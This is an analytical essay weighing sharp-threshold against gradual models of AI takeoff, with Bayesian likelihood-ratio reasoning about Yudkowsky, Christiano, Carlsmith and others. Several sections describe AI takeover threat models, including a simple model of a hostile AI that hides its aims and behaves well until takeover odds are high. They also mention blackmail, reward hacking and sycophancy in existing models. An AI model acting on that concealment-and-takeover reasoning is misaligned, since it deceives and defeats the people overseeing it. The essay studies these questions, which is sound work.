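# Early tests between sharp-threshold and gradual models of AI risk

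## The disagreement and what would count as a test

People who work on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, have argued for almost two decades about takeoff, the passage from AI with modest effects to AI that transforms or overpowers the world. They have argued most about whether takeoff would be abrupt or gradual. In the sharp-threshold model, AI risk depends on a single threshold. Before AI crosses it, a misbehaving system does limited harm and its developers can fix it. Afterwards nobody can correct a mistake, and experiments on earlier, weaker systems reveal little about what happens. In the gradual model, AI power and risk grow through intermediate stages, and people can observe and repair failures at each one.

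The argument goes back to a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades, while Yudkowsky expected a transition lasting between a few hours and a few years. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took up the gradual side in a 2018 essay, though he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. In 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares restated the sharp-threshold model in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that engineers can test their ideas only before AI crosses the threshold, and that those ideas have to work on the first attempt afterward.

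Much of how to prepare depends on which model is right. Preparation can rely on trial and error and on steering governments and companies as events unfold if takeoff is gradual, but the technical solution has to exist in advance if it is sharp.

### The charge that one model cannot fail

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticized the book's method. The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and reported that critics expect its work to destroy the world. They asked for a theory with some support from systems people can already examine, and granted that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) as proof. They called a theory of deep learning "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about earlier systems.

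Barnett and colleagues also objected to how Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour in today's language models. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that this behaviour is weak evidence about the models' motives, because developers trained the models to behave that way. Barnett and colleagues answered that one could say the same of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies, who might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a later forum post that takes the risk seriously, quotes the passage and agrees with it.

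One answer is that data are not the only grounds for belief. A commenter under a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that some dangerous behaviour would not appear until systems were very capable, so the case for expecting it has to rest on structural argument. This is a fair defence of holding the belief, but it gives an outsider no way to check it.

A better answer, which came out of forum exchanges over an earlier version of the complaint, is that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. Take the popular cartoon of a dog sitting in a burning room. People who warn that the fire will kill the dog also predict that the room will get hotter and brighter. Those predictions test their view against that of someone who expects the fire to go out, but not against that of someone who expects the fire to keep getting hotter and then, for some reason, leave the dog unharmed.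 That person and the people giving the warning expect the same things until the very end. If neither side can name an observation that would distinguish their views, the two views are equally untestable against each other.

In the dispute over the book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour in existing models, including blackmail in a test scenario and cheating on coding tasks. They claim that the list fits a theory of "alien drives" much better than the theory that AIs are easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item is recognisably human, so a theory of "human drives" fits at least as well. Both claims can be true, because the list may count heavily against the theory that AIs are easy to make nice but hardly at all against the theory of human drives.

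The two-place reply answers only part of the complaint. Critics in the same exchanges pointed out that theories differ in how much they rule out. For example, no number of days without Jesus's return would refute the belief that he will return some day, but his return would immediately refute the belief that he never will. The response was that each day without a return is still very slight evidence against the prediction. This seems right, and it means that "unfalsifiable" is a misleading word, because falsifiability comes in degrees.

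### Likelihood ratios

The degrees have a standard measure. Let S be the sharp-threshold model, G the gradual model and O an observable, meaning something people can check before any catastrophe and on which the models might disagree. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$\frac{P(S \mid O)}{P(G \mid O)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(O \mid S)}{P(O \mid G)}$$

The odds after the observation equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one model divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 2 is one bit of evidence. The table shows how several ratios in favour of a model change the probability given to it by someone who starts at 50% and by someone who starts at 10%.

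| Likelihood ratio | Bits | From 50% | From 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 55% | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 18% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 91% | 53% |

An observation has a likelihood ratio near 1 when its probability is about the same under both models, whether that probability is high or low. For example, if both camps gave a 1% chance to an AI proving a famous conjecture this year, a proof would be surprising but would not change the odds between the models.

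Four independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, have a combined ratio of about 2.1, which raises a probability of 50% to 67%. But independent observations are hard to get, since two benchmarks that measure the same AI systems are closer to one observation than to two.

Anyone who counts an event as support for one model must count its absence as evidence against that model. For example, an event might have a 60% chance under the sharp-threshold model and a 50% chance under the gradual model. If it happens, the ratio is 1.2 in favour of the sharp-threshold model. If it doesn't, the ratio is 40 to 50, and someone who started at even odds should now put the sharp-threshold model at 44%. So anyone who has become more confident in a sharp threshold because of how language models behave must be able to name behaviour that would have made them less confident. The same applies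 to a gradualist who cites the growing obedience of chatbots. Someone who finds ratios near 1 everywhere but is still 99% sure is relying entirely on the arguments that set their prior.

According to *Critical notice Sober*, the philosopher of science Elliott Sober holds that scientists can meaningfully test a theory only against one or more rivals. Under his criterion, the rivals must assign different probabilities to an observation once one adds auxiliary assumptions, the background claims that connect a theory to something measurable. Lutz (2010) objected in *On Sober's Criterion of Contrastive Testability* that Sober's restrictions on these assumptions are so weak that almost any theory passes.

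A similar objection applies to the AI dispute. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky expects regulators to hold back many useful AI products, and thinks a deceptive AI might hide how capable it is. An economy that shows little effect from AI fits the sharp-threshold model better with these assumptions than without them. A likelihood ratio therefore always depends on both the two models and their assumptions. It is most meaningful when each side has written down its assumptions beforehand and has grounds for them that do not depend on its own model.

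### Where a threshold could lie

"Sharp" is ambiguous between at least three claims, and evidence about one of them may have no bearing on the others.

A threshold could lie in capability growth, meaning that the ability of AI systems jumps with no half-working version along the way. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky compares this to a country acquiring an atomic bomb. The country goes from having no bomb to having one, with no slightly worse bomb in between to serve as a warning. He also notes that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

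A threshold could also lie in the feedback from AI to AI research. AI systems already help people build better AI systems, and the threshold is the point at which that help is strong enough for progress to speed itself up without further inputs. Yudkowsky compares the strength of this feedback to the neutron multiplication factor in a reactor, which is the average number of new fissions that each fission triggers. If a reactor starts with a million neutrons, after ten thousand generations it has about 45 at a factor of 0.999 and about 22 billion at a factor of 1.001. A change of a fifth of one percent in the factor, which may have happened quite smoothly, produces this difference.

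Astral Codex Ten doubts the comparison to a nuclear chain reaction, since AI research has no obvious counterpart to neutrons dying out and any AI that could keep improving itself would get there eventually. On that view, the useful question is whether each discovery makes the next one easier, because the AI doing the research is now smarter, or harder, because the easy discoveries are gone. Christiano thinks AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees on the order but thinks the gap might be a month or less.

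The remaining place for a sharp threshold is in consequences, at the point where AI could win a conflict with humans. Carlsmith, in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, defines this point through a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans by trying. From then on, safety depends on what the AI chooses to do rather than what it is able to do. He adds that people may not know when they have reached this point.

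Carlsmith divides such advantages into four types:

- unilateral, where a single AI agent could take over without help from any other;
- coordination, where a group of AI agents could take over together and is able to coordinate;
- short-term correlation, where humans would lose power if many agents grabbed for it within a short period, even without a common plan;
- long-term correlation, where the same would happen if the grabs were spread over a long period.

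Some of these types have sharper thresholds than others. A unilateral advantage is the classic case, and Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep any single system from having one. A coordination advantage is harder to prevent, because the natural defence against one powerful AI is other powerful AIs. With a long-term correlation advantage, people have time to notice one escaped system and deal with it before the next one acts. The sharp-threshold model is then close to the gradual one.

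Smooth growth in capability is compatible with a sharp threshold in consequences. Astral Codex Ten gives an invented example using perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. In it, the best score starts at 100 and falls steadily by one point a year, but the systems are useless at 80 and can take over the world at 79. Christiano replies to such cases that if benchmarks and money are the wrong measures, his opponents should propose better ones, and he will predict gradual change in those as well.

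The demand is reasonable, but meeting it would not settle the matter. The outcome of a conflict depends on the relative power of the two sides, and one can overtake the other on a particular day even if the power of both changes smoothly. The models differ here in the width of the zone around that point, where an AI might try to resist control and fail. Barnett and colleagues expect a wide zone and place Microsoft somewhere inside it, because nobody can simply switch it off but it still cannot conquer the world. If AIs make attempts they are likely to lose, a wide zone that is crossed slowly leaves room for many failures that people survive and learn from, while a narrow zone might leave room for none.

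The debate has often blurred a separate question, which is how much people can learn before the first critical try. Christiano has accused Yudkowsky of sliding between the claim that alignment must work on that try and the claim that earlier experiments can teach nothing. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), several commenters insisted that he means only the first claim. One of them compared the confusion to a painter who asks whether this month's sales will cover the rent and is told that sales bring in money. Everyone agrees that people can learn something about strong systems from weak ones, but they dispute whether it is enough. Carlsmith likewise treats this as separate from whether a first critical try exists. The moon landing worked on the first try because engineers could learn what they needed in settings where failure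 was tolerable.

This is why the two camps found it so hard to agree on a test. Christiano expects steady growth and Yudkowsky expects steady growth followed by sudden death, and, as Astral Codex Ten puts it, "these worlds look the same until you are dead". This is true of a threshold in consequences with a narrow zone around it. It is too strong for a threshold in capability or feedback, because a jump in capability would show up as a break in some curve, and a feedback threshold should show up in the pace of research.

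### Sharpness and timing

People on both sides easily confuse how sharp takeoff will be with how soon it will come, but an early takeoff could be gradual and a late one could be sharp. Speed is also distinct from sharpness. A textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA separates speed, meaning how quickly AI becomes superintelligent, from continuity, which it treats as a measure of surprise. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares a fast but continuous takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but very steep. The forecast it reviews, by the researcher Tom Davidson, has AI going from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, without any jump.

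Early arrival of powerful AI is therefore not evidence of a sharp arrival. If both models give powerful AI a 40% chance of existing by some date and it does exist by then, the likelihood ratio is 1. Defenders of the sharp-threshold model sometimes claim credit for having expected such AI when most people did not. They deserve that credit relative to most people, but not relative to gradualists who also expected it. Christiano has argued that a slow takeoff means larger effects on the world sooner, since weaker systems would already be changing the economy before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky objected that this argument holds the date of superintelligence fixed, when the expected date depends on how one thinks AI progress works.

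If AI arrives far earlier than established trends implied, the date can still provide some evidence about a threshold in capability or in feedback. That evidence comes only from how far the date is from the trend.

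## What the sharp-threshold model says will be seen beforehand

People who hold the sharp-threshold model expect the world to look fairly ordinary until close to the end. In the transcript of his debate with Christiano about takeoff, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky expects the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everybody "falls over dead in 3 seconds", with no period of faster growth first.

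He wrote that, whatever happens, somebody will be able to look back and find earlier, weaker systems that foreshadowed the last one. But he denies that a precursor with most of the final system's technology must also have had much of its effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, the pile of uranium in Chicago was almost self-sustaining but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but not ones that flew 80% slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

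Yudkowsky chose these cases because they were abrupt, so they are little evidence of how common such cases are. They do show that a technology can improve smoothly and still have abrupt effects. He gives three reasons to expect this of AI: feedback, generality and incentives.

### Feedback with a critical point

The reactor comparison is usually about what happens above the critical point, but anyone looking for early signs needs to know what happens just below it. Suppose that each improvement in AI leads, on average, to *k* further improvements. One initial improvement then leads to *k* in the next generation, *k*² in the one after, and in total

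$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k} \qquad (k < 1)$$

The total is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. When *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, stresses that the underlying physics is the same on both sides of the critical point.

The formula allows for some warning, though it might be short. Dividing 1 by the total gives 1 − *k*, so anyone who could measure the total at several dates could estimate when *k* would reach one. If *k* rose by 0.1 a year, the total would pass 100 about five weeks before that point and 1,000 less than four days before it. In practice people would get even less warning, because the improvements take time to arrive. When *k* is 0.999, only 63% of the eventual thousand improvements have happened after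 a thousand generations. Someone who measured the feedback directly would therefore learn much more than someone who watched total output.

The same arithmetic also weakens the argument, because crossing the critical point doesn't by itself make growth fast. At a factor of 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations. That is very little time in a reactor, where a generation lasts a fraction of a second, but it would be 13 years if a generation of AI research lasted a week. A takeoff within days requires either a factor well above one or very short generations. Yudkowsky assumes something like the latter when he imagines an AI that runs some thoughts 10,000 times as fast as a human brain and adds processors at will.

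He bases his estimate of a month or less between mediocre and great self-improvement on human history. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental systems to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time on an evolutionary scale. The conversion is loose, since AI development need not keep the proportions of human evolution.

### Small changes in design

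Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence that intelligence has thresholds is the leap in ability from chimpanzees to humans. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out in its supplement that chimpanzee and human brains have the same main parts, and that humans have no extra module for engineering. The human brain is three or four times larger, with some differences in wiring, and it evolved to that size gradually.

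In his 2021 version, Yudkowsky argues that natural selection favoured our ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, but the resulting brains could also design nuclear plants. Since evolution changes a species by adding a few genes at a time, he reasons, some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like design must bring competence in a huge range of new fields at once. AI developers might come across a similar addition.

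AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets out a narrower form of the argument. If brain size is the main difference between humans and their relatives, then extra hardware alone should make AI systems disproportionately better. The forum post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* applies the idea to higher levels of ability, suggesting that small changes in a system's settings could separate a good physics professor from Einstein, even if the system does not improve itself.

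On this view, developers would get little warning. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody knows what took humans past the threshold, so nobody can tell how near AI is to a similar one. They add that AI developers don't need long to increase a system's size three- or fourfold. OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. But that thousandfold growth equals about five successive fourfold increases, and none of them produced a system that surpassed humans as far as humans surpass chimpanzees. This is some evidence against the version in which size alone is enough. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, and say that the missing piece might instead be long-term memory, continuous learning or an entirely new architecture.

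Christiano objected that chimpanzees are nearly useless for human purposes because evolution did not select them for usefulness, whereas AI developers select for it all the time, so the usefulness of AI should rise steadily. He added that the prior probability of this explanation limits how much the human case can change anyone's view. Suppose a gradualist gives the explanation a probability *q*, and that the leap from chimpanzees to humans is just what one would expect if it is true. The leap then has a probability of at least *q* under the gradual model and at most 1 under the sharp-threshold model. The likelihood ratio in favor of the sharp-threshold model therefore cannot exceed 1/*q*, which is 2 if *q* is 1/2.

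Yudkowsky replied that stories that explain away inconvenient data often deserve a low prior. His better reply was that humans prove such designs exist, whatever evolution selected for. That seems right, but it doesn't show that developers will find such a design before shallower systems have changed the world. He conceded that gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small repeated adjustments, might follow a smoother path than evolution did.

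*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, another forum post, derives a test from Christiano's story. If evolution merely neglected usefulness, many species should be able to develop a primitive culture easily, perhaps after 100,000 years of moderate selection for it, even without bigger brains. If few species are that close, the leap is better evidence about intelligence itself. This is one of the few proposed tests that depend on animals rather than future AI.

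*Do any humans have the general-intelligence property?* holds that general intelligence is a distinct property and that its arrival in AI would give "no warning signs". A weak system that had the property would look just like a very capable one that lacked it. Developers could tell the two apart only with tools that read a system's internal workings, and without such tools they would probably train straight past the human level. A critic answered that a jump could just as well end at or below the human level, where developers could still learn from mistakes. A sudden gain is dangerous in the way the model requires only if it carries the system past the point where people can correct it.

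### When misbehaving starts to pay

An AI's incentives can change abruptly even if its abilities don't. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators does nothing suspicious, because it would get caught. An AI that can hide all of the meaning attacks, and it might come only two hours after the first.

A simple model shows why an AI's behavior might not change until it attempts a takeover. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 1, getting caught at 0, and behaving well for now at *w*, mostly because a better opportunity may come. It attempts a takeover only when the probability of success, *p*, is greater than *w*. If *w* is 0.97, the AI behaves the same way when its chances are 50%, 80% or 95%, and attempts a takeover when they reach 98%.

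This is the gap between "before" and "after" in the 2025 book. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares write, "After, the artificial superintelligence must never try to kill us, because it would succeed." *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the same online supplement, compares safety testing to trying out a coworker, Bob, as mock dictator of a town to see whether he would be a good dictator of the country. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still deny him the job.

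Developers could test a weak AI by trying to convince it that it has a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only AIs foolish enough to believe it. Any conclusion about a later AI would depend on an untested theory of how minds change as they become more capable. A commenter under *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* argued that gradual progress doesn't help: "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." Another replied that a new setting may not matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. But unlike the machine, an AI with hidden aims would have a reason to behave differently in the new setting.

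On this account, good behaviour is weak evidence that an AI has the motives its developers intended, because an AI with other motives would also behave well if it knew that it would get caught misbehaving. If both behave well almost all the time, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Yudkowsky even expects behaviour to improve before disaster. An AI that partly understands its situation will start to avoid whatever its operators would notice and dislike, and they will mistake this for success.

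One of the argument's two assumptions is that a hostile AI would hide its motives almost perfectly. If it revealed them once in a million conversations, its chance of getting through ten million without doing so would be about 1 in 22,000, and a clean record that long would be strong evidence of good motives. A gradualist in the same discussion doubted that AIs would hide their intentions flawlessly while still failing at other tasks. The argument can avoid this problem for AIs too weak to have hidden plans, but only because their behaviour reveals little about their successors.

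The other assumption is that waiting is worth a lot to the AI. A defender of the book granted that an AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected more powerful AIs to replace it soon. In the simple model, *w* would then be below 0.1, and people would probably see a failed attempt first. An AI that was content to leave the takeover to its successors would still wait.

### Testing the cookie reply

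Barnett and colleagues' comparison with a coworker's homemade cookies illustrates well what weak evidence does and doesn't justify.

Suppose that one coworker in ten million is a poisoner, and that poisoners are a hundred times as likely as other people to bring cookies. If a coworker brings cookies, the chance that they are a poisoner is still only about 1 in 100,000. We can trust the coworker because the prior is so low, which we know from long experience of people sharing food, and not because of the cookies. So the cookies are weak evidence of good motives too, but that is no reason to suspect the coworker, because weak evidence should leave our opinion of someone roughly where it started.

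Barnett and colleagues are right that the mere possibility of hidden motives is no reason to believe in them. But that doesn't make friendly conversation strong evidence of friendly motives. It is even weaker evidence if developers selected for it, just as bringing cookies to the office is weaker evidence of generosity if employees are fired for not baking.

Nobody has a comparable record of superintelligent AIs, so the prior has to come from arguments about training. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training produces complicated motives that nobody can predict from what developers reward. Barnett and colleagues think this argument relies too much on a comparison with evolution, which shapes brains only through the genome. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, which they compare to raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest. The child will very probably come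 to condemn it too. The prior depends mostly on this disagreement about training, which the cookie example doesn't affect.

Barnett and colleagues also say that the theory most naturally predicts AIs that people catch plotting to kill everyone. But the incentive argument predicts that a hostile AI capable enough to understand its position would hide its aims. If Yudkowsky and Soares use this defence, they can't treat visible misbehaviour as strong evidence that a capable AI is hostile. Such misbehaviour can still show that training gave a weaker system motives its developers didn't intend.

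### Byrnes's variant

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects a fast takeoff from a kind of system that doesn't exist yet. He thinks radical superintelligence will probably arrive less than two years after researchers widely understand how human-level AI could work. In a debate with Christiano a few years ago, he said that today's language models aren't early versions of such AI, so his belief in a fast takeoff implies nothing about how much money they will make. He compared his view to the law of conservation of energy, which is no less credible for not predicting how quickly tritium decays.

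In his view, language models are very good at recombining concepts from their training data but much worse at inventing new concepts, noticing contradictions in their beliefs, and permanently learning from both. They can do a little of this, but they would soon go off course if they repeated it many times. Once a system can repeat it reliably, he expects it to keep working things out, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero improved by playing against itself. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* similarly argues that a very strong mind needs many new algorithmic ideas, and that people who extrapolate from current architectures have to justify the extrapolation.

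Christiano replied that Byrnes's view does imply a prediction. If language models and similar systems transform the world first, takeoff will have been slow, whatever some other design does later. So Byrnes must expect their impact to level off before that point, and Christiano asked why it could reach $1 trillion a year but not $10 trillion. Suppose someone thought the limit was equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between $1 billion and $100 trillion. Three of the five ranges lie below $1 trillion, so that person would give the industry a 40% chance of passing that mark. If the gradual model made passing it certain, seeing it happen would favour the gradual model by a likelihood ratio of 2.5.

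Byrnes rejected this way of assigning probabilities. He said an industry of more than $1 billion was never in doubt, since translation alone was worth about $60 billion a year. This answer is fair for small sums but not for very large ones. He expected language models to level off as assistants to skilled people, though he said he could be completely wrong. He also thought the dangerous systems might include language models as components, which would make it harder to tell whether a new system used the old design or his new one.

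### The model's commitments

Lawfare's review of the 2025 book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled, including what happens before the first superhuman AI. Their claims about this period are modest. They think a fast takeoff is "decently likely", but say that the speed of takeoff doesn't affect the outcome. Commenters under *The problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputed this, and one thought that three years with near-human AI would make a takeover look three times less likely. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay on irretrievability is also about the need to succeed on one try. His 2021 remarks go further, and most of the commitments below come from them.

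The sharp-threshold model all but forbids some observations, at least in Yudkowsky's version:

- World output doubles over four years while humans are still in control. He called the absence of such a doubling "massively overdetermined".
- The technology that later becomes dangerous first earns trillions of dollars and attracts trillions in investment. In 2021 he called this "pretty darn prohibited", though he later allowed that the path might run through a commercial gold rush. Byrnes's variant allows large revenues from language models as long as they don't transform the world.
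- AI does all AI research while people remain in charge. He thought this could happen only after the end of the world, but didn't want to sound definite.
- AIs that understand their position, and can afford to wait, repeatedly attempt takeovers they expect to lose.

It expects others:

- The economy stays close to its trend, partly because regulators hold back useful AI products.
- Progress is uneven, and the decisive system may be an odd prototype away from the main investment.
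- AIs behave better as they learn what their operators notice.
- Any warnings are small anomalies in a successful science. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to the slight error in Newtonian predictions of Mercury's orbit, which hinted that the theory would fail at very high speeds.

It says little or nothing about the rest:

- The date of the threshold, and how far away it is.
- The near future of particular products. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if OpenAI's programming model Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead within two. If the gradual model had given steady growth a 60% chance and his model had given it 30%, steady growth would still favour the gradual model by a ratio of 2.
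- The shape of existing capability curves. He thought the dangerous technology might show its first large gains on tasks that few people measure. He and Soares accept that time horizons, the lengths of task that AI systems can complete, have grown roughly exponentially.
- A single year of 10% economic growth. He said his model didn't forbid it, but agreed that it would look more like Christiano's.
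- The way an AI would take over. *Resources for Part II*, also from the book's supplement, says that the extinction story in the book "isn't a prediction".

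## What the gradual model says will be seen beforehand

People who hold the gradual model agree that AI will have large effects and survivable failures before it could overpower everyone. They disagree about how long this will take and how far it will go. Christiano expects growth to become explosive without a jump, while others expect decades of change on the scale of electricity. The same observation can therefore count against one version of the model and fit another.

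### Christiano's argument from slightly worse systems

In his 2018 essay, which Yudkowsky answered passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano wrote that AI will be "merely very powerful" before it is incredibly powerful. The argument has four steps:

1. Before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world. Economic growth would be almost as fast, and military capabilities almost as great, as with the better one.
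3. Something that valuable attracts money. If a developer can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth somebody's while, six months earlier, to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform it. The reward would be "6 months of absurd profits".
4. The same reasoning applies to the AI before that one. So large effects come before the largest, and growth doesn't go from 3% a year to 3,000% without passing through 30%.

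The third step depends on competition, so jumps should be rarest where developers spend the most, which people can check. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a sudden improvement on earlier programs. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano thinks this happened because too few people cared about such problems to make the smaller improvements that would have come first. He expects far fewer such jumps if AI attracts trillions of dollars.

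Yudkowsky accepts the first step but disputes the second. He argues that an earlier system might contain 19 of the 20 insights behind a later one without having 95% of its intelligence, and that 95% of the technology need not produce even 10% of the effect. AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in Go. As an analogy, he asks where to find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value.

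Examples like these don't refute the second step, because Christiano only needs it to hold usually, for things that many people are paying to build. The Amazon example is also weaker than it looks, since a near-copy is worth little mostly because Amazon already has the customers. The best online shop before today's Amazon was last year's Amazon, and it was worth a great deal. Yudkowsky grants that an industry may earn money on the way to its final technology. He imagines a superhuman translator that sells well for six months, and asks what difference that makes if everyone dies anyway.

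The percentages also don't show how long the last part of the technology takes to build. Suppose an AI's effect grows as some power of the share of the technology that developers have completed. If 95% of the technology gives 10% of the effect, that power is about 45, and 90% of the technology gives about 1% of the effect. The effect then grows about a hundredfold over the last tenth of the technology. People can hardly miss that growth if it takes five years, but they see almost nothing in advance if it takes five weeks. So even if Yudkowsky is right about the percentages, Christiano could still be right that there will be warning.

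Yudkowsky has a separate objection to the third step. Investors need an exciting result before they put everything into a project, and the slightly worse AI might not provide one. This was a good objection when few companies were spending heavily on AI, but it is weaker when many are, because they then build the slightly worse AI whether or not anybody foresees its value.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about deployment. Christiano thinks today's AI is slow to deploy, powerful AI will be fast to deploy, and the AI in between will take an intermediate time. Yudkowsky replies that most of the delay is legal and bureaucratic. Governments could already raise output a lot by opening borders and allowing more houses, but they don't, so he sees no reason for them to let AIs build the houses. Better AI shortens the technical delay but not necessarily the legal one. This leaves a gap in Christiano's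 argument about economic output, and a smaller one in his argument about what AI can do.

### What the chimpanzee exchange settles

Christiano's answer to the chimpanzee example is that developers select for usefulness and evolution didn't. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this by comparing evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit all along would never have had such a jump.

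A commenter under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a forum post about the same example, pointed out that this answer doesn't require developers to be better at optimising than evolution, only to optimise for something different. Culture does little for an animal's short-term fitness, which is all evolution responds to, but it contributes to usefulness, which developers want directly.

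Christiano adds that if general intelligence is so useful, designers will accept higher costs or lower speed to get it early, so it should first appear in systems weaker than humans. Yudkowsky called this "very plausibly true" but doubted that it would provide much extra time. He thought the first general AI might already write code and do arithmetic far better than our ancestors could when they became general. Its developers could also give it a hundred times as much computing power, and he saw no reason why it would then take five years to become dangerous.

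After this exchange, the chimpanzee example is weak evidence for either side. Humans show that such designs exist, but not when developers will find one, and Christiano's answer doesn't show that the intermediate systems will last for years. Astral Codex Ten tries to convert the time scales, though it calls the comparison very forced. The seven million years between chimpanzees and humans are the same fraction of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared as about one year is of the history of AI since 1955. A year between chimpanzee-level and human-level AI would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, but nothing suggests that the two histories run in proportion.

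### Explosive growth without a jump

Christiano's takeoff is slow only in comparison with Yudkowsky's. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* describes it as much faster than any mainstream view.

The forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence compares the views using a scenario in which, in 2028, AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The views differ on how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make each year. In the fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or days. In the "slow" view, AI can speed up its own development only if it also automates the physical work behind it. Physical technology therefore starts to accelerate before AI can do all of science, but the world still becomes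 unrecognisable within years. Many people who are sceptical of the risk expect no takeoff, with research only somewhat faster than before or no faster.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect AI to become far more capable than people and to speed up its own improvement, and both think the result could be disastrous. Both can accept smooth benchmark curves until late in this process. They differ mainly about the few years before its end, when Christiano expects to see growth and technology accelerate and Yudkowsky doesn't.

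Those years wouldn't necessarily be safe. Raemon, a commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten, finds the gradual version potentially more frightening because the situation would keep changing while people tried to carry out their plans, and fairly unintelligent systems might cause a catastrophe before superintelligent ones existed.

### A continuum of power

Engineers usually make things safe by building successive versions and fixing in each one what went wrong in the last, as they did with cars and planes. Barnett and colleagues expect this to keep working while AI is in the middle of the continuum, with roughly Microsoft's level of power. AIs there could resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people could learn from the cases where control failed.

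Some proponents of the gradual model say that releasing models, noticing problems and patching them has already worked once. OpenAI did this between GPT-1 and GPT-5, and its models became much more obedient, although nobody discovered a solution to alignment. These proponents think the most plausible future risks are those that existing systems already show, such as sycophancy (flattering the user) and reward hacking (gaming the measure used in training).

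This version of the gradual model depends on how long AI stays partly controllable, while Christiano's depends on how fast the economy grows. World output could double in four years even if AI was partly controllable for only a few weeks. AI could also be as powerful as Microsoft for ten years without much effect on growth. Economic figures are therefore a poor test of this version.

Barnett and colleagues write that iteration should work unless AI goes "instantaneously" from too weak to resist control to strong enough to destroy humanity. This claim is too favorable to their own view, because each round of iteration takes time. Somebody has to notice a fault, find its cause and train a new model. If a round takes six months, a three-month transition is hardly better than an instantaneous one. Their example of people who make their descendants more intelligent over many generations avoids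 this problem only because children take so long to grow up, whereas AI progressed from GPT-1 to GPT-5 in about seven years.

Microsoft may also be easier to correct than an equally powerful AI, because its employees can refuse orders, talk to journalists or quit, and because it can't copy itself. But an AI that needs somebody else's data centres also depends on people, so the comparison is still useful for systems that haven't escaped.

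In the online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the speed at which AI matures hardly matters. They compare AIs to enslaved dragons that grow up, nod to each other and roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. The reply is fair but incomplete, because slow growth would help the owners much more if young dragons showed what they wanted than if they hid it. The continuum argument depends on AIs revealing their faults while they are still weak, which the incentive argument for a sharp threshold denies.

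### Slow diffusion through institutions

The third version comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent.

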